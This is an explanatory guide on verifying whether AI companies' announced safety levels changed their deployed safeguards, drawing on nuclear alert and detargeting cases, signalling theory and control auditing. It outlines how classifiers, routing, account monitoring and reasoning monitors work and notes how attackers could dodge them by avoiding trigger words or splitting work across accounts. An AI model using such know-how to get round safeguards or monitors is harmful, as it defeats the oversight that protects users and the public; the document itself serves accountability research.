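# How to tell whether an AI company's announced safety measures changed its deployed safeguards

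## What it means for an AI company to raise its safety level

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to large language models over the internet. The models and most of the safeguards against their misuse run on computers that the companies own or rent. When a new model looks more dangerous than its predecessors, its maker may announce a higher level of protection. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated a stricter safety standard for a new Claude model, and OpenAI did it in February 2026, when it launched a coding model with extra safeguards against hacking. Customers can read the announcement and the model's replies, but they cannot see the software that implements the safeguards, and the company can change that software at any time without telling them.

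A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits or detects harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. An announced measure is a safeguard or safety level that a company publicly says it has adopted. A deployed control is a safeguard that is running now, on a stated product and for stated users. A company may announce a measure that no deployed control implements, or one whose control was already running before the announcement.

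### The layers of an AI service

Companies use several safeguards together because each one can fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence in depth in the *International AI Safety Report*. They write that, according to developers' own reports on models released up to July 2025, attackers who craft inputs to get around a model's safeguards succeed about half the time when given ten tries.

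Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's network. The service looks up the account, which may have special permissions or restrictions. It puts the system prompt, a set of hidden standing instructions, before the user's message. A classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks some requests or replies, may check the request. The service may also route the request to a different model from the one the user selected. The model that answers has learned in training to refuse some requests, and another classifier may check its reply. Later, monitoring software searches the traffic for accounts that misuse the service. Security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a separate layer that plays no part in handling requests. It protects against theft, since someone who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's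 other software.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in March 2026, describes most of this arrangement for cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model assigns the reply a risk category and determines whether the user may see it. Accounts that trigger the classifiers often enough get closer automated analysis and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

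| Layer | What it does | How quickly the company can change it | Could an ordinary user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to decline certain requests | Days to months, since it takes more training and a new version of the model | Partly: refusals are visible, their cause is not |
| System prompt | Gives the model hidden instructions before the user's message | Minutes | Rarely, unless the model's manner changes sharply |
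| Classifiers on requests and replies | Flag or block risky traffic | Minutes for a threshold or an on/off setting, days or more for retraining | Yes, if a block appears; people with harmless requests may never meet one |
| Routing | Sends some requests to another model | Minutes | Only if the product shows which model answered, or the answers get clearly worse |
| Account rules | Tighten access for suspect users and loosen it for vetted ones | Minutes for one account, weeks for a vetting programme | Only the people whose own access changes |
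| Monitoring after the fact | Searches past traffic for misuse | Hours to days | No, short of a warning or a ban |
| Weight security | Keeps outsiders and staff from copying the model | Minutes for a permission, months for new infrastructure | No |

Companies publish no figures for these times, so the ones given here are rough orders of magnitude for software of each kind. Even so, an outsider would have difficulty tracing changes, because users can hardly see several of the layers that a company can change fastest, and a refusal, the most visible event, could come from any of three or four layers.

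Controls also move between layers. OpenAI used to train its models to follow a single policy on when to ask the user before taking a risky action on a computer. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it moved that policy to the system message, partly so that it could update the policy rapidly. It can now change the policy by editing the message instead of retraining the model. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, combines a trained control with an account-level one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model learned a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which rules out most hacking requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI applies this boundary to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so two people can ask the same model the same question and meet different safeguards.

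Some controls do not last long. OpenAI moved suspicious users of its February 2026 coding model to a less capable model. By the time of its March system card, it had stopped doing this for cybersecurity and started blocking individual messages instead.

### Capability thresholds and their labels

The rules for when these layers must get stronger are in a company's safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards apply once a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine contain capability thresholds, eleven contain measures to protect the weights, and all twelve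 contain measures for the deployed product.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. To set one, a company starts with a way a disaster could happen, such as a person with an ordinary science degree making a biological weapon. It then sets the threshold at the abilities a model would need to give that person serious help. The company tests new models, and any that reach the threshold should not go on sale without the stronger safeguards.

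Tests seldom show conclusively whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, so companies also strengthen safeguards when they cannot rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so for new models in 2025 because testing could not exclude that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Similarly, OpenAI applied the safeguards for hacking to GPT-5.4 Thinking after the model passed all three of its tests for warning signs of that ability, though the company said it could not be certain the model had it.

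Astra went through both stages. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's top level of hacking ability. It said it was isolating test environments, restricting network access, strengthening encryption of the weights and using monitors that read the model's reasoning. Customers could not have noticed these steps because the model was not yet on sale. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

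A precaution of this kind can later look unnecessary. OpenAI says it applied its stronger biology safeguards to GPT-5 mainly to prepare the organisation for later models. A randomised trial then had novices attempt virology tasks in a real laboratory, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well, including GPT-5 in the later part of the study. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached the threshold, but the safeguards had still been in place. A company that announces a higher level is making claims about both what the model can do and which controls are running, and evidence about the first doesn't settle the second.

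Each of the three big companies has its own labels, and all three sets are still in use, though they have shifted.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, uses the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) only for the protections that the company maintains on existing models. Earlier versions also listed required controls for future levels. Anthropic found those lists too rigid, and for future models it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. ASL-3 remains in use and covers classifiers at least as robust as the company's first generation, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

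OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. The labels apply to a model separately in each domain. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, counted as High for biology and hacking but fell below High for the ability to improve AI itself. Astra was the first model to reach Critical.

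Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps the company's critical capability levels and adds lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe.

The specific safeguards required at each of these safety levels are not fixed. Google DeepMind reserves the right to wait until a model reaches a level before choosing specific measures. Anthropic warns that the specifics of its ASL-3 protections may change, but promises to keep them at least as robust. Companies have good reason to keep this flexibility because attackers adapt, but it prevents outsiders from using the simplest test, checking the safeguards against a list of required controls.

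### What an announcement can correspond to

A company that announces a higher safety level may have added **a new control**. With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor to customers' sessions, modelled on one it had been running internally. The monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions while it works with tools, and can pause or end a conversation that looks seriously wrong. OpenAI says no similar monitor had covered its outside customers before.

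The announced measure may instead be **an existing control under a new label**. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI writes of "activating" the safeguards for High biological capability, but it had already described those safeguards for GPT-5 and had treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High in the same domain. The wording isn't false, since the controls have to be switched on for each new model, but it doesn't imply that protection increased. Security measures are especially open to this kind of relabelling. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company still displays (Anthropic, 2026), notes that many of the planned security measures were already in place. Google DeepMind's framework explicitly lets the company judge that its existing measures provide adequate security for a model that has passed a threshold. A new control and a relabelled old one behave identically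 after the announcement, so only a record of how the product behaved beforehand can distinguish them.

A third possibility is **a control that covers only some products or users**. OpenAI's message blocks for GPT-5.4 Thinking applied only when the company had agreed not to retain a customer's data and the user had not joined its programme for vetted security workers. In other cases, it relied on monitoring and later enforcement. A tester with an ordinary account might never encounter the block and wrongly conclude that it did not exist. Results for the same model can also differ widely between users. One announcement reported that Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that called for a working demonstration of a software attack under standard access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access scheme for defenders.

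Finally, there may be **no change**, because the company never switched the control on, did so only in a test system, or announced it too early. Unlike relabelling, this leaves users without the protection that the announcement describes. It can happen without bad faith. When OpenAI announced stricter internal requirements for Astra in August 2026, it also said that it was pausing work that did not yet meet them. OpenAI was open about the fact that not every system complied yet, but another company might not disclose such a gap or might not know about it.

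A control can also change without an announcement, which matters as much. Companies have done this in documented cases, and they design their systems to allow it. Anthropic's 2024 plan provides for regular updates to the classifiers as new tricks are discovered, and for changes to the model's prompting when a proper repair is not ready. These changes are meant to tighten protection, but the same settings can also loosen it, for instance to reduce false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Under its current policy, Anthropic either keeps to the practices described in its Risk Reports or reports departures it judges noteworthy, generally in a later report. The reports come every three to six months, so a change made just after one of them could be in place for six months before the public learned of it.

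A company can also apply safeguards to a model without giving it the corresponding label. OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, below High in every domain but still gave it the full safety training, including the part on biology.

### Why companies withhold detail

Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing their settings, but they have a legitimate reason not to, because the details help attackers. Attackers could avoid the words that trigger the first classifier if they knew them, and if they knew how many flags lead to a review of an account, they could stop one short or spread the work over several accounts. OpenAI lists this kind of fragmented work among the threats it plans for with Astra. Its public account of the safeguards summarises an internal report, and it withholds the remaining details in part because attackers could use them. It has also shown its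 detailed scenarios for biological attacks to selected outside experts but not to the public, because the scenarios themselves could be dangerous.

The argument for withholding details is strongest for how a control works, and weaker for whether it is running, on which products and since when. An attacker could still benefit from knowing which product lacks a real-time block. But OpenAI disclosed this kind of difference in coverage for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so at least one company has judged the risk acceptable.

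Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its Risk Reports not only for public safety but also to protect trade secrets, meet legal obligations and preserve privacy. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. Readers can then at least ask whether the missing passage would have helped an attacker or only a competitor.

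## How nuclear watchers and auditors tell a signal from real readiness

Governments, like AI companies, announce changes to systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and they have their own good reasons to keep the details secret. Nuclear analysts have spent decades comparing leaders' statements with the state of the weapons. Two of their cases closely resemble the problem of AI safety levels. In 2022 Russia announced that its nuclear forces were moving to a higher state of readiness, and in 1994 the United States and Russia announced a change to a setting in their missiles' computers. Auditors deal with a related problem inside companies, where a documented control can still fail in use.

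### The Russian alert of February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin met his defence minister and the chief of the general staff on camera. He complained of Western sanctions and "aggressive statements" by NATO leaders, and ordered Russia's deterrence forces into a "special regime of combat duty" (the translation used in Bugos's *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert*, 2022). Many news organisations took this to mean a higher state of nuclear alert, according to Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin’s Nuclear Forces?* (2022).

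Specialists were less sure. James Cameron of the Oslo Nuclear Project pointed out in Good Authority that the phrase did not match any known Russian alert level. Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, later told lawmakers that it was not a technical term in the Russian system as her agencies understood it, KEYT reported. An established alert level normally comes with a list of actions for units to take. Because the phrase matched no known level, analysts had no such list to check the forces against.

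The next day the Russian defence ministry gave a narrower account, saying that the shifts on duty at the command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range air force had gone onto enhanced combat duty. The headline of the report by the Russian news agency Interfax, *Strategic Missile Forces, Northern, Pacific fleets, long-range aviation put on high alert* (2022), described the forces themselves. A command-post crew is much smaller than a missile force, so anyone who read only the headline would have looked for the wrong change.

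American and British analysts looked first for movement. Russia can move its truck-mounted long-range missiles out of their bases and hide them in forests, send more missile submarines to sea, and load nuclear weapons onto bombers. It stores the warheads for its shorter-range weapons apart from the launchers, usually at least several kilometres away, according to Podvig (2022), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia would have to bring the two together before it could use these weapons, and Podvig thought the United States would almost certainly notice.

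| Possible step | What it would add | Could outsiders see it? | What they knew by late March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-mounted missiles leave their bases | Makes the missiles harder to destroy | Yes, by satellite | No sign of it |
| More missile submarines go to sea | Makes the submarines harder to destroy | Yes, by satellite | No sign of it |
| Crews load nuclear weapons onto bombers | Lets bombers take off armed | Yes, by satellite | No sign of it |
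| Warheads for shorter-range weapons leave storage | Brings them within reach of their launchers | Very probably | No sign of it |
| Command posts add staff | Makes a response quicker and more reliable | Hardly | The Russian ministry reported enhanced duty for the shifts |
| The command system becomes able to transmit launch orders | Lets an order reach the weapons | No | Unconfirmed |
| Leaders issue provisional launch authority | Allows retaliation if an attack cuts them off | No | Unconfirmed |

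According to Breaking Defense's *No ‘noticeable’ changes to Russian nuclear posture* (2022), a US defence official said on 28 February that Washington had seen no "noticeable muscle movements", but added "at least not yet". Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, reported no "significant change". On 8 March Haines gave Congress a more careful account in her *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022). She said Russia had not publicly announced a heightened nuclear alert since the 1960s, and that her agencies had observed no force-wide changes beyond those seen at tense moments in recent decades.

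Haines's wording does not rule out changes in part of the force, or the kinds of changes Russia had previously made without announcing them. She could call the forces' behaviour ordinary because American agencies had a long record of watching them through earlier crises.

Podvig also pointed out that Russia and the United States each keep more than 1,000 warheads at very high readiness all the time, and that their land-based missiles can launch within minutes of an order, so a new alert could change little about those weapons. The lack of movement was good evidence that Russia had not taken the large steps in the table, but it did not mean that its forces were unready.

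Podvig revised his reading as evidence came in. Right after the order, his best guess was that it concerned the command system. He explained in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public that in peacetime Russia configures this system so that a launch command cannot get through. A leader could press the button, but "the button is not connected to anything". Putin might have ordered the military to connect it. After the ministry's statement, Podvig thought the military might only have added people to the crews. A month later he judged that the special regime had mostly meant more staff and instructions to be vigilant, but he did not rule out that Russia had also opened communication lines or issued provisional authority to launch.

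James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, also thought the command system might have changed, and believed that the alert applied only to selected people and units. Neither man had observed such a change. They were reasoning from how they believed the system worked, so their reading is best treated as a plausible possibility that satellites could not rule out.

Haines thought that Putin's main purpose was to deter NATO countries from doing more for Ukraine. The United States did not change its own alert level, but it canceled a planned test launch of a Minuteman III missile, according to the Russian research institute PIR Center. An order can therefore affect its audience with little change in the forces, so a strong reaction is poor evidence of readiness. In May, Haines told senators that a stronger signal would be another large nuclear exercise with a large-scale dispersal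 of mobile missiles, bombers and submarines, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported, and satellites could have seen such an exercise.

### The 1994 promise to stop targeting each other

The older case is closer to an AI company's announcement because it involves reassurance. On 14 January 1994, presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their long-range nuclear missiles. The *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, set a deadline of 30 May.

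A long-range missile carries a computer that stores the coordinates of one or more targets. Before the changes announced in 1994, American missiles on routine alert held settings from real war plans. The armed forces would change these "weapon-system control settings" so that three of the four American missile types held no target information (White House, 1994). The fourth, Minuteman III, would hold coordinates in the ocean because its older computer needed a constant reference to stay aligned. The statement included only one sentence about Russia's measures, which said Russia had told the United States they were comparable.

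Detargeting changed software and data. Nobody had to move or dismantle a missile, so a satellite photograph would look the same before and after.

Detargeting was also easy to reverse. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997), a specialist in nuclear command systems at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional subcommittee that Moscow could restore the wartime targets of all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds, with one order over a computer network. He added that the United States could re-aim its missiles just as quickly. Russian officers gave longer times, according to Waller (1997) in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*. The commander of Russia's missile forces said on American television that most missiles needed "a matter of minutes", and an admiral allowed an hour for those on submarines. Even an hour would have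 given an outside observer little chance to notice the change and respond.

No observer could tell whether missiles were detargeted. Defense Secretary William Perry had conceded in a 1996 letter that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting", which the Republican congressman Curt Weldon quoted when he opened the 1997 hearing (*Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, 1997). Clinton meanwhile kept telling audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, a claim Weldon's staff counted 130 times.

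That June, during the debate recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon proposed that the president state in writing whether the United States could verify by technical means if a Russian missile was aimed at it, how long it would take to aim the missile again, and whether a missile launched by accident would automatically revert to an American target. Ronald Dellums, the Democrat who replied, shared the concern but objected to making the president certify answers that nobody could establish, and preferred a report. Weldon's questions are still useful for any safety claim about a setting, because they cover whether anyone can check the setting, how fast its owner can undo it, and how it behaves when something goes wrong.

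The main dispute was over the third question, whether detargeting made anyone safer. The answer depends on how a launch happens. In an accidental launch, a fault fires the missile. In an unauthorised launch, a crew or commander fires it without orders. In a mistaken launch, leaders order a strike because they wrongly believe an attack is under way.

Detargeting could help most with accidental launches. Anthony Lake, Clinton's former national security adviser, said that it had "very significantly reduced" the possibility of an accidental Russian launch. But detargeting could only reduce the damage, since it doesn't stop a faulty missile from taking off. Blair accepted this benefit for American missiles, which would land in the ocean, but not for Russian ones. Their current setting was a "zero flight plan", but they kept their old targets in memory, and he said that if one were launched by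 accident, it would immediately switch back to its main wartime target.

In The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer gave an account of how Russian missiles worked that conflicts with Blair's. He thought the missiles received their targets along with the launch signal, so Russia had very little to detarget. He still believed the agreement made an accidental nuclear war less likely. If he was right about the missiles, Russia had presented an existing arrangement as a new measure, as AI companies sometimes do with their security measures. Without inspections, the public could not tell whether Blair or Felgenhauer was right.

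The setting gave less protection against the other two dangers, an illicit launch and a strike ordered by mistake. Blair noted that people who launched an American missile illicitly could easily restore its wartime target first. If leaders ordered a strike by mistake, their order would restore the targets too. Such a mistake was a real danger. In January 1995, eight months after the detargeting deadline, Russian commanders mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the alarm led to an emergency conference with Yeltsin.

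So the American half of the agreement probably brought a real but narrow benefit, while the benefit of the Russian half is unknown. The United States apparently continued to honor its half. In answers that Aftergood published in *DoD Responds to Questions on Nuclear Targeting* (2012), a senior Pentagon official told Congress that all American land- and submarine-based missiles were still aimed at the open ocean, though this claim, too, came from the government that owned the missiles.

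A safety measure can work even if nobody can verify it. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, which argues for acting alone to lower missiles' readiness, gives the example of submarines that stay out of range of their targets. They cannot join a hasty strike on a false warning, whether or not the other side knows where they are. The paper also argues that verification can do harm, because an opponent who can see missiles standing down can also see them returning to readiness in a crisis. Without verification, though, outsiders lack a sound reason to rely on a safeguard, even if it works.

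### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists and political scientists have a general theory of when to believe a statement that nobody can check. They call such a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the basic model. According to Trager's summary in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), they showed that cheap talk can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

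A standard version of the model can be applied to a safety claim. Let the true strength of a company's safeguards be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number. The public wants to believe the truth, while the company wants the public to believe a number that is higher by 0.05. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The company cannot credibly announce its exact number, because it would always be tempted to add a little. At best, three grades of statement remain believable:

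- "weak", for values from 0 to about 0.13
- "moderate", from about 0.13 to 0.47
- "strong", from about 0.47 to 1

The most flattering grade covers more than half the range, so it is the vaguest. If the company wants the public to overestimate by 0.25 or more, even these grades carry no information.

The numbers are artificial, but they illustrate why cheap talk can be informative on one subject and useless on another. Russia and the United States both wanted to avoid an accidental launch, so each had some reason to believe the other about detargeting. Their interests diverged more over who should appear stronger in a crisis. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Trager found that cheap talk by an adversary can still change beliefs about its intentions. In his model, the threatened state can rearm, look for allies or strike first, so a threat may bring consequences that a state with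 no hostile plans would rather avoid. Other governments could therefore learn something about Putin's intentions from his order, but very little about his missiles.

A costly signal is a statement or act that would harm the sender if it were untrue. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their own hands, usually with a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

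A tied-hands signal works only if someone can find out that the speaker has broken the promise. If a false claim brings a benefit B, and exposure has probability p and brings a loss L, then, leaving aside other motives, lying is worthwhile whenever B is greater than p × L. When the loss is ten times the benefit, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above one in ten. For detargeting, p was close to zero, so even a very large L would have added little credibility. Legal penalties for false claims can raise L for an AI company, but someone still has to detect the false claims.

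Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended the scheme by asking when the speaker bears the burden of a signal and whether that burden depends on keeping the promise. The nuclear base is Quek's example, and the AI examples show how the same logic could apply to a safety claim.

| Kind of cost | When and whether the speaker pays | Military example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
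| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Paying for months of outside testing before a launch |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Guarding and staffing that base every year | Running a classifier on every request |
| Reducible | Now, but the speaker can recover it by keeping the promise | Preparations that only pay off if the state acts | Leaving a deposit that an auditor returns after a clean year |
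| Tied hands | Later, only if the speaker breaks the promise | A public threat that voters remember | A specific, dated promise written into customers' contracts |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a promise more credible when the costs were high, but only the reducible kind did when they were low. Small gestures, such as a modest budget for safety testing, may therefore persuade fewer people than companies hope. One act can also combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. Similarly, a classifier that a company has built, must pay to run and has promised to its customers would fit into three rows of the table.

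Costly signals are evidence of what the sender wants and is willing to pay for, but they don't establish that its software works. A sincere company can spend heavily on a classifier and then connect it to the wrong product. Auditors have a more direct way to check whether a safeguard works.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors test a control in two stages. They first assess its design effectiveness, which is whether it would do its job if everyone followed it as written. Then they assess its operating effectiveness, which is whether the people and machines responsible for it made it work throughout the period under review. Reports on technology companies' controls often come in two types that reflect this distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, commonly six or twelve months.

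At a hypothetical AI company, no engineer may change the score at which a classifier blocks a request without a second engineer's approval. An auditor testing the design of this control reads the rule and examines the software that enforces it. The auditor checks whether engineers can approve their own changes, whether an emergency account can bypass the check, and whether the rule covers every product that uses the classifier. If the auditor finds an emergency account, but its use triggers an alarm and a review within an hour, the auditor might accept the design.

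To test whether the approval control works in practice, the auditor needs a list of every change made during, say, six months. The list has to come from the system that runs the classifier, because a list of approved changes would omit any made without approval. Suppose the system recorded 400 changes. The auditor picks 25 at random and checks whether each was approved before it was made. For 23 of them, the approval came first. The other two were made from the emergency account, and nobody reviewed them until three days later.

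The company had the control and described the rule accurately, but the control failed to operate as designed. The auditor would want to know how far the two engineers moved the score, which products the changes affected and how long the looser setting lasted. One change that switched the classifier off for a weekend could matter more than the other 399 together.

Even if all 25 changes had been in order, the auditor could have said with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of all changes broke the rule, which could still mean some 40 changes. A clean sample of 60 would lower that limit to just under 5%. Auditors therefore also question staff, watch them work, inspect records and carry out the control themselves, here perhaps by attempting an unapproved change on a test copy. Under auditing standards, staff's answers alone are not enough evidence that a control works.

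By this measure, the public evidence for detargeting was weak even on the American side. The White House described a design, and Miller, the Pentagon official whom Aftergood quoted, later said that the practice continued, but both statements came from the organisation in charge. An AI company's launch-day announcement is similarly weak evidence. It may describe a good design, and the control may well be switched on that day, but operating effectiveness can only be shown over a period of operation, which has not happened yet.

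### Applying these methods to AI

A company that announces a higher safety level wants to look safer, as the two presidents did in 1994, whereas Putin wanted to look more dangerous. If the company exaggerates, it will probably claim stronger protection, wider coverage or an earlier start than it has achieved. But it partly shares the public's interests, because it would also suffer if its model helped someone carry out an attack. Its statements therefore deserve some weight, and more where exaggeration would gain it little, such as when it admits that a control doesn't cover certain products.

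AI safeguards differ from nuclear forces most in what outsiders can see. Satellites can watch a missile leave its base, but they cannot watch someone change a classifier setting. Almost every AI safeguard is hidden, like the command link in Podvig's first guess. Nuclear watchers have to infer behaviour from the equipment they can see, because no outside test short of a launch would have revealed where a Russian missile was going to land. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's behaviour directly. A tester can send it the same thousand requests before and after an announcement and count how many it refuses, but still has to infer which safeguards produced the results.

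Satellite images can cover many bases, but a tester with an ordinary account can check only one product under one set of rules. When a control covers only some customers, as OpenAI's message blocks for GPT-5.4 Thinking did, a tester can learn little about other accounts from the results of one.

Haines could compare the situation with earlier crises because American agencies had been watching Russian forces for decades. Testers can make a similar comparison for an AI model only if someone tested it before the company announced its new measures. That can leave little time, since a model may be on sale for only a few months before a new one replaces it.

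Findings about missiles and AI safeguards can both go out of date quickly. Even if inspectors had checked every missile in June 1994, their finding would have been out of date ten seconds after Moscow sent a new order. An AI company can change a threshold within minutes, so a good test result may not stay accurate for long. Regulators of some machines compare a fingerprint of the installed software with that of an approved version, but few outsiders can do this with a commercial AI service. They can repeat their tests, which is a rough version of how auditors carry out a control themselves, but without an auditor's access to logs and staff.

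Unlike detargeting, a classifier also uses computing power on every request it checks and causes some false refusals. People outside the company can see these refusals, which makes them the nearest thing in AI to a missile truck on the road. They are a less reliable sign than a truck, because a precise classifier may block very few harmless requests. If testers find no false refusals, the weight of that evidence depends on how likely they were to encounter one.

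Public testing can make a company's announcement more believable. A company that expects outsiders to test its product every week is more likely to be exposed than Moscow was in 1994, so it has more reason to keep a specific promise. This works for safeguards that affect replies. Monitoring after the fact and the security of the weights leave almost no trace in a conversation, so an outsider with only a chatbot account is about as poorly placed to check them as Congress was to check the Russian missiles.

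## Turning an announcement into claims that can be checked

In a typical safety announcement, a company describes what its new model can do, lists some protections and adds a few plans. Nobody can test all of that at once, so a tester first has to split the text into separate claims and work out what an outsider would see if each one were true.

### Listing the claims

The tester first saves dated copies of the announcement, the model's system card and the company's safety framework, because companies edit their web pages. The tester then goes through the text sentence by sentence and fills in a separate row of a list for each control, even when one sentence names two.

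The table below shows the seven fields filled in for one sentence from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025): "Real-time classifier guards based on Constitutional Classifiers are deployed for Claude Opus 4." Constitutional Classifiers are classifiers that Anthropic trains on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden conversations.

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the example |
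|---|---|---|
| Control | The mechanism itself, not the name of the safety level | Separate models that read requests and replies and block some about biological weapons |
| Model | The exact version | Claude Opus 4 |
| Product | The app, the programming interface, a partner's cloud service | Anthropic's own services and its partners' platforms |
| Users | Who is covered and who is exempt | Everyone except customers whom Anthropic has vetted and exempted |
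| Date | When the control started, and when it ends | Launch in May 2025, with no end date |
| Prior state | What was running before | Refusal training and older detection tools |
| Outside sign | What a user should see if the claim is true | Opus 4 blocks some dangerous biology requests, sometimes in the middle of a reply |

The sentence gives only the control and the model. The other entries come from elsewhere in Anthropic's documents, and the limit to biological weapons comes from a footnote. If no document gives an entry, the tester leaves the field blank and asks the company for the information.

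Outsiders may not even know which model a product runs on. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of findings by the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that a spokesperson said Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety tests applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been using a new model. If so, Google had changed the model behind the product without changing the product's name, and its published tests covered the wrong model.

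The tester should fill in the last field before running any test, since almost any result can look like confirmation afterwards. For the security of the weights, the correct entry is usually "nothing". For other measures, small details can help. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a user said Opus had stopped mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. Another reader replied that the safety filters had ended the chat, because Opus itself gives a warning first. If that is right, a reply that stops without warning is better evidence of a classifier than an ordinary refusal is.

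### What each verb commits the company to

A company that says it has "activated" or "deployed" a control is claiming that the control is running now, so a tester can look for it. But companies also activate whole standards, and then the reader has to find out which controls belong to the standard and check each one separately.

When OpenAI says a model is "treated as" High in cybersecurity, it has decided to act as if the model had that ability. The reader has to look up what the framework requires for a High model to learn what this means for the controls.

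A company that says it "may" do something has not committed to doing it. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it "may employ a warning" against a suspicious account, restrict the account or ban it. That statement would still be true if a user sent suspicious requests for a month and received no warning. Such statements should not count as protection, but they are worth keeping because they can explain a later change. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it might "remove or adjust" its new protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, so removing them for that reason would not have broken a promise.

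A statement that a company "plans to" do something can be checked only if it gives a deadline. Anthropic gave one of its 2026 safety goals a target date of 1 January 2027, so anyone could have asked on 2 January whether the company had met it. Its 2025 plan to describe stronger protections in "a future update" had no date by which it was due. Qualifiers such as "preliminary", "initially" and "some" also belong in the list, because they often show where the control falls short of the headline.

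### Finding the framework that applied

Many claims can be understood only by reading the company's safety framework, so the tester needs the version in force on the day of the announcement. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Edits made in the months before the announcement also matter, because a company can meet its standard either by strengthening the protections or by lowering the standard. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, which are more reliable than a summary on a web page.

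A company can also have more than one framework. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to satisfy California's AI safety law and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary framework. A tester should note which framework a claim refers to.

### Four companies with a similar claim

Some companies publish enough for a reader to fill in many more of the seven fields than others do. By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards dealt with the danger. Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, compared what they had published.

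| Company | Safeguards on use | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, with an outline of the plan and test results | Strong protection against most non-state attackers, but not against some insiders |
| OpenAI | Classifiers, with an outline of the plan and test results | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no detail | The second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND |
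| xAI | "Filters", with no explanation of what they are | Enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker |

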